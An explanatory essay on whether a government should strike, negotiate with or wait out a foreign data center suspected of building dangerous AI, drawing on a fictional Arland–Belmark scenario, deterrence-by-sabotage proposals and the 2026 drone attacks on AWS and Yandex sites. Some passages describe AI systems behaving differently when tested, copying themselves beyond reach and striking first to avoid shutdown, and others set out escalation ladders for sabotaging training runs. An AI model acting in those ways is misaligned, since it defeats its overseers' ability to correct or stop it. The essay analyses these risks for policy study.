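# Force or diplomacy against dangerous AI facilities

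## The choice and its terms

A government that believes a foreign data center is producing, or is run by, a catastrophically dangerous AI system has four broad choices. It can destroy the site, negotiate with whoever controls it, try to reach terms with the AI itself, or wait. The subject lies between the theory of war and the study of AI safety. Much of it concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans on a wide range of mental tasks, and superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all of them. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, urges American policymakers to run a scenario exercise on whether, when and how they would intervene to stop a Chinese AGI project.

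Arland and Belmark are invented rival countries, and each could do the other great harm in a war. Arland has watched by satellite as Belmark built a very large data center, and in the past month its cooling units have started running. Then an engineer from the site defects. She says that a new system will be complete within weeks, that it is far more capable than anything Belmark has built before, and that several of the people training it doubt they will be able to control it. Belmark's government says the site serves ordinary commercial customers. Arland's analysts think the engineer is sincere, but they cannot tell whether she is right.

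Arland can strike, wrecking the building or its power supply to stop the work. It can talk to Belmark, asking for a halt or an inspection and offering something in return. Backing that offer with a threat of force is coercive diplomacy. Arland can also try to talk to the AI, which makes sense only if the system has goals of its own and can keep its word. Or it can wait, watching the site and preparing its defences. These options interfere with one another. A strike probably ends talks for a long time, and a demand for inspection warns Belmark that a strike may follow, which gives it a reason to move whatever it most wants to keep.

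### What stands on the site

An AI facility is a data center that trains or runs advanced AI, together with the power supply and chips it depends on. The research group Epoch AI, which tracks such sites through satellite images and permits, counts nearby buildings as one data center if they share an owner or operator and run hardware specialised for AI. The chips sit in cabinet-like racks. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a standard rack holds 72 chips and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times what a rack uses in an ordinary data center. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so liquid cools the chips and large outdoor chillers release the heat. Electricity comes from the grid or from gas plants on the site, with diesel generators as backup. OpenAI's center at Abilene, Texas, was to need as much power as the city of Seattle, cost $32 billion and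 take about two years to build.

A project of that size is hard to hide because the chillers show up in satellite images. However, Epoch AI points out that outsiders often do not know who is using the chips. Arland can therefore estimate the size of Belmark's site with some confidence, but its only source on what the chips are doing is one defector.

The chips supply compute, or computing capacity, for training AI models and running them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes a model as a network of connected nodes. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and training adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. Pre-training, the stage that uses the most compute, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Post-training then refines the model with much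 less compute. Running the finished model is called inference, and it happens every time someone gives the model a question or task.

What a strike can destroy depends on how far the work has gone. In the middle of pre-training, the product is a set of partly adjusted weights, and losing the chips halts the run, at least until Belmark finds others. Once training is over, the product is a file that anyone with a copy can run on other hardware, and bombing the original building would not destroy copies held elsewhere. Belmark might keep a copy in another city, a thief might have one, and some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. A capable enough system might even copy itself. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think that a superintelligence could easily spread copies of itself through the internet.

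Attacks on AI facilities do remove compute, and a model with few chips can run only slowly or in few copies. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy notes that a country short of compute may fail to compete even when it has the same models as its rival. There is some dispute over how much a single site matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that methods for spreading work over several data centers have made many projects less dependent on a single large one. Epoch AI still expected single-site training to remain the norm for about two years, because the sites were growing fast enough.

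This makes the engineer's "weeks" ambiguous. If pre-training is still going on, Arland has some time. If only the refining is left and a copy is stored elsewhere, Belmark could finish at a smaller site, and it may already be too late for a strike to stop the work.

### Three dangers

Arland's ministers might all agree that the site is dangerous and still mean different things.

Some will fear a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder can impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so. This fear assumes that the AI works and obeys Belmark. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, doubt that such a lead is possible, because its holder would have to meet many demanding technical conditions to keep the harm from a retaliatory attack below the level of disaster. CNAS adds that a state with AGI must still turn it into wealth and power, and that the attempt may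 fail. Delaney argues that supremacy depends on the gap in capabilities, so arriving a week ahead would not bring it. But even if the fear is mistaken, a government that believes its survival is at stake may attack, which is the possibility that worries Patell and Guest.

The engineer warns of loss of control, where an AI system acts against its operators' wishes in ways they cannot stop. The fear is understandable, because training rewards a model for what it does while its reasons for doing it remain largely unknown, and current systems can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes behave differently as a result, as Rendall and colleagues explain. Definitions disagree about whether the loss must be permanent. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the international report's wording, that regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible", and bases its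 whole framework on the difference between the two. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), which compares definitions, notes that the European Commission's code of practice does not treat the loss as necessarily irreversible, whereas several expert reports describe it as having no clear path to recovery. The difference matters to Arland because a strike might be part of the effort to regain control where that is still possible, but would accomplish very little against a system that has already copied itself out of reach.

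Another danger is deliberate misuse, in which the AI obeys a user who wants to do harm, for example by designing a new biological weapon. A small group with a copy of the weights may be able to do this without a lead over anyone, so the danger grows with every copy. But a leak that lets rivals catch up shrinks the leader's margin, and with it the danger of a decisive advantage. The same theft could therefore calm a minister in Arland who fears a decisive advantage and terrify one who fears misuse.

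Arland's chance of persuading Belmark to stop depends on which danger it raises. Belmark wants an advantage over Arland, so Arland's fear of that gives Belmark no reason to stop. But loss of control would hurt Belmark too, and probably sooner. Delaney similarly argues that a superintelligence that escaped its American makers could disempower both the United States and China. Arland can therefore present the engineer's warning as a shared problem. However, Belmark may well suspect that Arland is using safety to hide a fear of falling behind, and it might be partly right.

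### Preemption and prevention

A preemptive strike is meant to forestall an attack that the striker believes to be imminent. A preventive strike targets a danger that is not imminent but that the striker expects to grow. Preemptive strikes are rare, and the textbook case is Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967, which opened the Six-Day War. Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor was preventive, since the danger was a bomb that Iraq might build later. The legal right of self-defence covers preemption far more readily than prevention.

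Whether a strike is preemptive or preventive depends on what is imminent. At Belmark's site, it is the completion of a system. As far as Arland knows, Belmark is planning no attack and may never launch one, so a strike now would be preventive, however few weeks remain. The deadline makes it feel like preemption. Israel felt the same pressure in 1981, when the threat was distant but the chance to stop it was about to pass. A strike would be preemptive if Arland learned that Belmark was about to use the finished system against it, for example to disable its nuclear forces. A system that had escaped its operators' control and was already attacking networks abroad would be a harder case, because Belmark would not have ordered the attack.

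Most proposals about AI facilities are preventive, meaning that they concern projects that look likely to yield something dangerous but have not yet done so. They include the best-known one, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which states deter a dash for superintelligence by threatening to sabotage it. Writers nonetheless often use the word "preemptive". RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* includes the potential for a "preemptive strike" in its game-theoretic model of the race between the United States and China. Delaney calls attacks on AI projects "pre-emptive" while describing a danger that would probably mature over months or years. Burdette and Demelash use the exact term in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The loose usage is older than the AI debate. Washington and London described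 the 2003 invasion of Iraq as preemption, although Iraq was not about to attack anyone.

### From protest to missiles

Arland has options between bombing and doing nothing. Delaney ranks the harsher measures by severity, from cyberattacks to nuclear weapons, and mentions sanctions, export controls and proxy wars as more indirect pressure. Missile attacks on data centers are kinetic strikes, meaning physical destruction by bombs, missiles or drones, as distinct from cyberattacks or covert sabotage. The judgments in the last column below are about what the acting state could undo if it later found it was wrong.

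| Measure | Effect on the AI facility | Can the acting state undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Protest or private warning | None directly | Yes, though leaders find a public ultimatum hard to withdraw |
| Sanctions and export controls | Less money and fewer chips over time | Mostly: it can lift them, but the target may have found other suppliers |
| Cyberattack | Delay, or damage to a training run | Partly: operators may restore the work, but lasting distrust is likely |
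| Covert sabotage of cables or grid connections | An outage | Partly: repairs are possible if nobody has died |
| Assassination of researchers | Loss of expertise | No |
| Kinetic strike | Destruction of buildings and chips | No: the owner can rebuild, but the deaths and the act of war remain |
| Nuclear use | Destruction far beyond the facility | No |

The milder measures can also do lasting damage. Delaney observes that an attacker might plant malicious code in a training run, or simply claim to have done so, and that the victim might then be unable to trust its own model for military work. The attacker could not easily undo that doubt later. There is still a good argument for starting with milder measures. States already treat cyberattacks as a normal part of rivalry, while missile strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects would break with accepted practice. Gradual escalation also makes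 the limits clear to the other side and leaves time to negotiate. The argument is weaker for Arland than for most states, because sanctions can take years to work and Arland may have only weeks.

### Why there is no safe default

A cabinet that cannot tell whether the engineer is right may strike a harmless site (a false alarm) or leave a dangerous one alone (a miss). Ordinary caution favours waiting, because waiting usually has option value, which is the gain from keeping a choice open until one knows more. Next week may bring a second defector or an inspection. A strike gives up that gain, kills people and may start a war. It may also destroy the evidence, so that Arland never finds out whether the alarm was false, and it gives Belmark a strong reason to put its next project somewhere less visible.

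But waiting has option value only while a strike could still work. If the weights leave the building, bombing it will no longer stop the system. Rendall and colleagues argue that the only chance to stop a superintelligence determined to resist would come before it reached that level. Arland also cannot count on a clear signal that it is time to act, and unmistakable proof may arrive too late to be of use. A state can enlarge its data centers and training runs in small steps, none alarming enough to provoke a rival, which is why Delaney lists the absence of clear red lines among the reasons to doubt that anyone would intervene.

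Talking may reduce the difficulty but does not remove it. An agreement with Belmark faces a commitment problem, meaning that it may fail because one side will later have the power and the motive to break it. Patell and Guest explain that AI makes this worse because penalties that would restrain a state today may look trivial to it once it holds a decisive advantage. Talks with the AI face a similar obstacle. People may fear that the system will gain the upper hand, and the system may expect them to shut it down. Rendall and colleagues argue that each could therefore have an incentive to strike first, even if both would rather cooperate. While Arland talks to Belmark or the AI, Belmark's engineers or the system itself can make another copy.

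## The case for destroying the facility

Almost nobody argues for simply bombing data centers. The writers who come closest treat a strike as the last step in a larger plan. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants states to enforce a worldwide ban on building dangerous AI. Dan Hendrycks and two co-authors want rivals to deter each other from racing towards superintelligence. Jacob Stokes wants Washington to work out what it could do if China were about to reach AGI first.

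### Force behind a worldwide ban

On 29 March 2023 an open letter called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Yudkowsky, who had been writing about the dangers of superintelligence for some twenty years, refused to sign. He wrote in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), published in *Time* magazine, that the pause was better than nothing but the letter asked for too little. He expects that if anyone builds a superhumanly intelligent AI with anything like present methods, everyone on Earth will most likely die. He argued that nobody knows how to make such a system care about people, and that one that does not care will put the world's matter and energy to other uses. Engineers usually learn from their failures, he argued, but nobody would survive the first failure here. He thought that making superintelligence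 safe could easily take thirty years.

In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposes that states shut down the large computing clusters, cap the compute that anyone may use to train a model, and lower the cap over the years, with no exemption for governments or armed forces. They would also track every specialised chip sold. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, he says, the members should be ready to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also asks nuclear powers to accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" if that is what it takes to reduce the risk from large training runs.

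The force in this plan resembles law enforcement, because one announced rule binds everyone and a state can avoid the airstrike by keeping it. Yudkowsky rules out violence by private individuals, and a lone attacker could not bring about a worldwide halt anyway. The plan also avoids the difficulty of detecting when a lab has crossed the critical line, which troubles Arland. Yudkowsky thinks a lab could cross it without noticing, so he does not rely on foreign spies to notice. They only have to find a large cluster, which is far easier. The drawback is that the members might bomb a site that broke the rule but was doing nothing dangerous.

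Arland cannot currently use this justification, because the airstrike Yudkowsky describes would enforce a treaty ban. People have drafted such treaties, but Belmark has not signed one.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, dismiss a voluntary moratorium as unrealistic. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They point out that armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger a pause, such as hacking, and that each side would suspect the other of working in secret. But they agree with Yudkowsky that states will abandon a treaty without a threat of force behind it.

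They think such a threat already exists, and call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which any nuclear attack would have brought a ruinous reply. A state that races to build a superintelligence to gain a monopoly on power endangers its rivals if it loses control of the system, and could dominate them if it keeps control. The rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project however they expect it to turn out.

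Rivals also have the means to disable a large AI project, because it is easy to spy on and hard to protect. No state can currently defend an above-ground data center against hypersonic missiles. Building one underground would take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Hackers and disloyal employees could still compromise it, and rivals could sabotage it during the long construction or threaten something else that the state values. Any government considering a race must therefore expect at least one rival to disable its project, so a rational government will not start one.

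Hendrycks and colleagues call deterrence by threat of sabotage the default regime because states need not negotiate it, only recognise the position they are already in. They expect a stalemate that postpones superintelligence. RAND's game-theoretic model of the American and Chinese race also has mutual sabotage as its dominant equilibrium, though the result of such a model depends on the payoffs assigned to each outcome. The regime would still require a good deal of work. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to announce which actions would provoke which responses, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody attacks a site that merely serves customers. They also want an understanding that nobody will fortify data centres, modelled on the 1972 treaty in which Washington and Moscow limited their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. Critics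 doubt that threats of sabotage would deter anyone.

Sabotage would escalate in steps. States would begin with espionage, then covertly interfere with a training run so that it fails or yields a disappointing model. They would then move to open cyberattacks on the data center or its power supply, followed by physical attacks on the same targets. In the last step, they would attack many data centers at once or threaten assets unrelated to AI.

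Although kinetic attacks have a place on the ladder, Hendrycks and colleagues call them "likely unnecessary" because they expect the lower steps to be enough. The results of a training run are hard to predict even without interference, so a developer may not realise that an outsider has spoiled one. A state can therefore do serious damage with little diplomatic fallout. Hendrycks and colleagues also expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand inspections. Missiles still matter to the theory because a developer might frustrate hackers by isolating its network. The claim that no project is safe would then depend on nobody being able to shield a large building from a missile.

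MAIM is of limited help to Arland because it is a theory of how to keep states from starting a race, and Belmark has already built its site. If Arland's ministers followed MAIM's escalation ladder anyway, they would try spying and sabotage before they considered a strike.

### What Stokes recommended

Stokes, a former White House official who works on Asian security at CNAS, published *Superpowers and AGI* on 27 August 2026. He assumes, rather than predicts, that AGI is imminent or already exists, and asks how the rivalry between the United States and China would develop when one of them was close to AGI, when only one had it, and when both did. He warns that these phases may blur together if AGI's arrival is neither sudden nor observable.

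Stokes's passage on force concerns the state that has fallen behind. That state could steal or reverse-engineer the technology, or sabotage the leader's systems through infiltration or cyberattack. Stokes thinks such sabotage might not provoke large-scale retaliation. The last option is kinetic attack, which he says "would be the most dangerous", as quoted in TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*. He still treats it as a real option, including preventive strikes before China has AGI, and Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes him saying that conventional munitions can destroy data centers. Stokes adds that bombing would cross a threshold the United States and China have never crossed, and that planners would have to weigh the risk of general war.

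Stokes stops short of recommending a strike. One of his nine recommendations is the scenario exercise on intervention, and another is to open diplomatic channels with China and put AGI on the agenda. At an online event a week after publication, he urged American agencies to start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures.

The headline on Wilkins's article, with its "time to consider", is close to this. TechRadar's headline turned an option in a list into an instruction. The OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public database of AI incidents, calls the strikes a "recommendation" and reports that critics widely condemned it. *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, also treats the report as advocacy and compares talk of attacking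 civilian infrastructure to terrorism.

These accounts overstate what Stokes wrote, but his critics have a point. A government that rehearses a strike learns which sites it would hit and what evidence it would consider sufficient, which makes a strike easier to order. It may also learn that a strike is a bad option, which would be a good reason to hold the exercise. But the *Global Times* editorial suggests that Beijing may not distinguish testing an option from favouring it. In a talk on *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, Mark Beall, who used to work on AI policy at the Pentagon, called the idea of bombing data centers irresponsible and warned that it was taking hold in capitals around the world.

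### One argument with five premises

Yudkowsky, Hendrycks and Stokes disagree on many points, but anyone using their work to justify a strike on Belmark's site would have to argue roughly as follows.

1. The system at the facility threatens a catastrophe.
2. The government can recognise the danger while there is still time to act.
3. A strike would stop the danger, or delay it by enough to matter.
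4. The risk of war that the strike creates is smaller than the danger.
5. No peaceful means would do.

If all five premises are true, the government should strike. The argument fails if any one of them is false, so it is weaker than it may sound to a cabinet. Suppose a minister gives each premise an 80 percent chance of being true and treats them as independent. The chance that all five are true is then 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent.

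The premises are not really independent, though, because the greater the danger, the greater the risk of war that a government could reasonably accept to remove it. One commenter on the copy of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* at LessWrong, a discussion forum, argued that nearly everyone will think Yudkowsky's proposals deranged if the risk from AI is about 1 percent, and that nearly everyone will come to accept them if it is 50 percent or more. Yudkowsky relies mostly on the size of the danger, since he compares the risk of nuclear war with the death of everyone. Hendrycks and colleagues rely more on the claim that stopping a project is easy. Stokes leaves the comparison with the risk of war largely to the exercise he proposes.

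Any state can make this argument. If China cannot be trusted with AGI, TechRadar asks, why should anyone trust the United States with it, and would China be justified in bombing American data centers? Yudkowsky can answer that his ban covers everyone. Hendrycks and colleagues accept the symmetry and build their theory on it. A minister in Arland who wants the country to keep building large data centers cannot give Yudkowsky's answer, and must explain why Belmark could not use the same five premises against Arland.

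### How Belmark could come to dominate

The argument that one developer's dominance could lead to catastrophe begins with the speed of AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a developer running 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human pace. They call the result an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems design the next generation of AI without human help. Even if those copies sped up progress only tenfold, ten years of development would take one year. A developer that started six months before its rivals could then gain the equivalent of five years of ordinary progress before they began.

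That speed would then produce weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish "subnuclear dominance" from a "strategic monopoly". A state with subnuclear dominance could subdue its opponents while their nuclear weapons still worked, perhaps with a cyberweapon that wrecked a country's infrastructure all at once. A strategic monopoly would be a decisive strategic advantage in the full sense, because it would also defeat the nuclear weapons, for instance by locating submarines and mobile launchers or by shooting down the missiles that survived a first strike. Mitre (2025) gave an example closer to the present in his testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*. He asked what the government would do if a company announced a model equivalent to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of human ones. Such a model could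 upset the balance between attack and defence in cyberspace without any new physical weapon.

The political scientist James Fearon disputes the nuclear part of this argument. In his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he argues that AGI will not give anyone a reliable way to disarm a well-prepared nuclear power in one strike, or a perfect defence against its missiles. An attacker could never test such a complicated operation under real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random, keep crucial systems disconnected from outside networks, and find other ways to deliver a warhead. So even a state with an enormous economic and military lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

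Destroying every one of a rival's hidden warheads is a demanding task. Suppose Arland keeps 100 warheads hidden, and Belmark's new system can find and destroy each of them with 99 percent reliability. If the attempts succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one warhead survives is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. With 99.9 percent reliability it is still almost 10 percent, and without a rehearsal Belmark would not know which reliability figure was right. However, the attempts may not be independent. If every launcher depends on the same communications network, one flaw in it could disable them all, and a very capable AI might be good at finding such flaws. Fearon's disconnected systems and alternative means of delivery would partly address this risk.

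Fearon's argument is stronger where the rival has a large and varied arsenal. Hendrycks and colleagues list what superweapons might do, but they do not show that any would work reliably enough for a country to risk its survival on it. Their best reply is that a superintelligence might find something nobody has thought of. That is possible, but it is a poor reason to start a war because nobody could ever disprove it. Fearon's argument offers no reassurance to a state without nuclear weapons, or to one whose few missiles all sit at the same base.

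Some also doubt that a powerful AI would quickly give its owner power. According to CNAS, AGI would bring geopolitical gains only once it could do specific valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives. *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, published by The Cipher Brief, argues that a lead of a few months means almost nothing to an army, because armed forces need years to absorb AI and turn it into an advantage in battle. Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, expects AGI to add to the existing security landscape, as earlier information technologies did, and thinks the comparison with nuclear weapons is misleading.

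These doubts are persuasive if the AI resembles a large supply of skilled workers, but less so if it is superintelligent, since a system that far exceeds human planners could also speed up the work of absorbing it. It would still need factories, materials, flight tests and trained soldiers. Some of these could be ready sooner, though probably not all of them within weeks. If Arland fears only dominance, it therefore still has a chance to respond after Belmark completes its system. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States use such time to make itself more resilient and to develop counters to AI-enabled weapons, whatever course the race takes. The danger to Arland thus depends partly on what it does at home.

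The argument from subnuclear dominance holds up best. Belmark might cripple Arland's economy through cyberattacks, or coerce Arland's smaller allies, without giving Arland a reason to use nuclear weapons. Another argument is the harm to people under the winner's rule. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and Anthropic, an American AI company that competes with Chinese developers, argues that powerful AI could remove that limit. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly fear an unshakable totalitarian regime. These outcomes would be terrible, but a war between nuclear powers could well be worse, and a minister whose case rests only on them will find it hard to show that the risk of war is smaller.

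### How Belmark could lose control

Fearon's argument is less reassuring about loss of control. Nuclear weapons deter governments because a government has a country to lose, but an AI that has escaped its operators may have nothing that a missile can threaten. Hendrycks and colleagues describe several ways people could lose control of AI. Companies and armies might hand over decisions one by one until nobody could take them back. Someone might deliberately release a dangerous system, or automated research might outpace the safeguards at a developer that was trying to be careful.

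Of these dangers, only the last, runaway recursion, gives Arland much of a target. It needs a great many chips, and in its early stages it would probably take place at one or a few very large sites. Gradual dependence on AI has no single location, and one person with a copy of the weights could release a system from almost anywhere. Runaway recursion also fits the five-premise argument best, and the defector's warning about Belmark's engineers points to it.

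Hendrycks and colleagues think that a full-speed recursion would lead to loss of control by default. They argue that safeguards on current systems are unreliable and that the first generation in the recursion would inherit that weakness. Developers cannot rehearse the later stages without running the risk they want to measure. If control fails, there may be no way to return to a safer state. Competition also tempts developers to take chances. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, says that AI companies already cut corners on safety because they are in a race.

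This is a serious argument, but it does not establish how likely a catastrophe is. Nobody has seen a full-speed recursion go wrong, and the claim that failure is the default rests on reasoning about untested systems and the warnings of prominent researchers. The argument also needs to explain how an escaped system would cause a catastrophe. Hendrycks and colleagues offer a scenario, which they describe as a simplified baseline, in which the system takes over robots and uses them to release biological weapons. CNAS is sceptical about the conversion of AGI into power, but it still lists large-scale loss of control among the ways AGI could alter the balance of power.

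Fearon also expects serious harm from AGI, but he worries most that it will help individuals and small groups make biological, chemical and radiological weapons and undermine social cohesion through mass subversion. If he is right, the danger is grave, but destroying Belmark's data center would do little to reduce the threat from copies and rival models elsewhere.

Sarah Kreps, whose chapter appears alongside Fearon's, thinks the greatest danger may be the long period before AGI, when governments cannot tell how far their rivals have got and may miscalculate. She suggests a faster and more open race could be safer. Brundage disagrees because he thinks speed itself causes accidents. If Kreps is right, a strike that delayed Belmark by a year or two could make Arland less safe by prolonging the uncertainty.

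The choice of risk threshold also matters. Before the first atomic test in 1945, some Manhattan Project scientists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million, and the test went ahead because calculations put the risk below that. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to stay near Compton's figure, and they fear that rivalry will lead officials to accept a chance of catastrophe above ten percent. By Compton's standard, Belmark should probably not run its system, since its own engineers doubt that they can control it. But that does not settle when Arland should attack. A minister who applied the limit to Belmark's system would also have to apply it to a missile strike, and few people would put the chance of a strike leading to a catastrophic war as low as three in a million.

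## What striking a data center achieves

The third premise in the argument for a strike is that destroying the site would stop the danger, or delay it long enough to matter. Until 2026 there was almost no evidence on this. Then Iran attacked Amazon's data centers in the Persian Gulf, and Ukraine attacked those of Yandex, often called Russia's Google. Both countries were trying to hurt a wartime enemy, not to stop a dangerous AI. The attacks are good evidence of how much damage a data center suffers and how quickly its owner recovers, but only indirect evidence of whether a strike could halt an AI project.

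### Amazon in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026, in retaliation for American and Israeli attacks, Iranian drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services, which rents computing power and storage to other companies. Another drone damaged a third, in Bahrain, when it came down nearby. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) describes the strikes as the first publicly confirmed military attack on data centers capable of running AI. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) reports that the drones damaged the buildings and interrupted the power, and that the fire-suppression systems then caused water damage. Iranian state media said that the Bahrain site supported American military and intelligence operations. NDTV's *Iran Claims It Attacked Amazon Data Centre In Bahrain* reports that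 Iran's Revolutionary Guards gave much the same reason when they claimed further attacks on the site in July.

AWS divides each region into zones of one or more data centers, so that customers who spread their work across zones can survive the loss of one. One zone in Bahrain failed in March. AWS advised customers to move their work to other regions, and most did so before a second zone failed in April and took the whole region offline. Those who had stayed could no longer move their work out. MongoDB, a database company whose service runs partly on AWS, warned in *Impaired Cluster Operations* that its customers could no longer move or back up anything they kept in Bahrain.

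As of September, AWS could not restore access to its Bahrain region or to one of its three zones in the Emirates, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. Data stored only in those places was permanently lost. By then, most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or copies made while the data was still accessible. AWS planned its next report on Bahrain for early 2027, nearly a year after the first attack.

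The attacks did lasting damage to the sites but much less to the customers, because most had time to leave. A demand for inspection would also give Belmark time to leave.

### Yandex in Russia

Ukrainian drones hit Yandex data centers at Sasovo on 8 October, Kaluga on 9 October and Vladimir on 11 October. UNN's *They struck our data centers, so we responded* reported that President Zelensky called the first strike a response to Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centers. Those attacks had damaged or destroyed data centers of at least eight Ukrainian companies since 23 September, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's Yandex data centers housing two top supercomputers*.

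Payments, online shops and taxi bookings failed across Russia. Yandex restored access to its main services only in late October, its engineers explained in Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026). They opened a new cloud zone in 13 days, a job that normally takes months. By the end of November, users of its file-storage service could reach 99.99 percent of their data because Yandex had kept copies of each file at different sites. Its cloud business could not recover 2.84 percent of customer data, although customers who had used its backup tools lost nothing, according to TechRadar's *Yandex users may have lost their data for good following Ukraine strikes*.

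Two of the sites also housed the three supercomputers Yandex uses to train its AI models. In late October Yandex announced that all three were undamaged and that it was setting them up at new sites to continue training models. CNews' *Суперкомпьютеры «Яндекса» уцелели после атак БПЛА. Их разворачивают в новых локациях* (2026) noted that the company gave no date for the restart. The announcement suggests that two earlier predictions were wrong. After the fire at Sasovo, Tom's Hardware thought the two machines there had little chance of survival, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* expected a further setback for Russian AI, since sanctions make the machines' American chips hard to replace. Yandex has an obvious interest in looking resilient, but if its account is right, the attacks interrupted its AI training without destroying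 the supercomputers it needs to continue.

This is weak evidence about an attack on a leading AI project. The largest Yandex machine ranked 19th among the world's supercomputers in 2021 and 101st in June 2026, and the Council on Foreign Relations expected the strikes to have minimal effect on the global AI race. A state trying to destroy chips with heavier weapons than drones would probably have destroyed more of them. The evidence on data is stronger because, in both wars, data stored in several places nearly always survived, while data stored in only one place was often lost.

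### A model of compute denial

Neither war can show how long a full-scale attack would delay a leading AI program. In 2026, a researcher mentored by Delaney tried to estimate this with a quantitative model of attacks on U.S. and Chinese compute. The model covers each country's whole AI effort, far more than the single site that worries Arland.

The model measures progress in effective compute, which combines the number and speed of the chips with the efficiency of the software. If a new method trains an equally good AI with half the computation, every chip counts double. The target is the effective compute needed for an AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers, or for superintelligence. The model projects each country's chips from a forecast of global growth and Epoch AI's data on existing clusters. China starts with about 14 percent of the world's compute. Its share falls to 9 percent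 by the time of the attack, on the assumption that Chinese firms lose some of their routes to American chips.

Software improves as compute grows, because researchers need chips to test ideas and, increasingly, to run AI systems that help with the research. An attack therefore slows a country both by removing chips and by slowing the search for better methods. To estimate the delay, the researcher runs the projection again with less compute and measures how much later the country reaches the target.

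| Scale of attack | What the attacker destroys | Effect in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Either the largest data centers or chip production | Data centers alone: little delay. Chip production alone: much more, if the attack comes early |
| Medium | Both at once | A peak delay not much longer, but one that holds up better when the attack comes later |
| Maximal | Both, and then most new compute as it comes online | The longest delay, though the attacks must continue |

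Destroying data centers alone achieves little, because most of the chips a growing program will use do not exist yet. Suppose Belmark has 100 units of compute and expects to triple its stock every year, to 300 units after one year and 900 after two. Arland destroys 90 units, but the factories keep delivering new chips on schedule. Belmark then has 210 units after one year, about four months behind schedule, and 810 after two, about five weeks behind. The real delay is longer than five weeks because Belmark has also lost the research it would have done in the meantime, but its compute keeps catching up with the original schedule.

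An attack on chip production reduces the future supply of chips, and in the model its peak delay is nearly ten times that of an attack on data centers alone. Overall, the researcher estimates that attacks on compute would delay a country by roughly one to five years. If the attack comes in the last year before superintelligence, the delay is at most about three years, however large the attack.

The defender can reduce these figures by pooling its surviving chips. In one version of the model, the government gives the leading developer nine-tenths of the country's remaining compute, and the developer uses all of it for research. If this developer previously owned a fifth of the country's chips and used 37 percent of them to serve customers (the model's starting figure), about 13 percent of the national total was doing its research. After an attack that destroys 90 percent of all chips, pooling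 gives the developer 9 percent of the original total, or about 70 percent of its earlier research compute. If the attack destroys only 80 percent, the developer has 18 percent for research, more than before. In the model, pooling almost cancels the effect of a medium attack, and a minimal attack can leave the leading project better off.

These results are the main reason to distinguish delay, which would only postpone Belmark's system, from denial, which would keep Belmark from ever building it. The researcher concludes that attacks on compute can cause delay, but that a country determined to continue would eventually succeed.

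### How much the estimate depends on its assumptions

In the model, the defender keeps racing and pays whatever it costs to rebuild. This is the most pessimistic assumption for the attacker, and it may be wrong. Investors and insurers might refuse to finance a data center that a foreign power had just threatened to bomb, and a government might decide that the project was not worth a war. Either would make the delay longer, possibly much longer. Pooling could also work less well than expected, because it requires companies to give up their chips, and machines scattered over many sites may work together badly.

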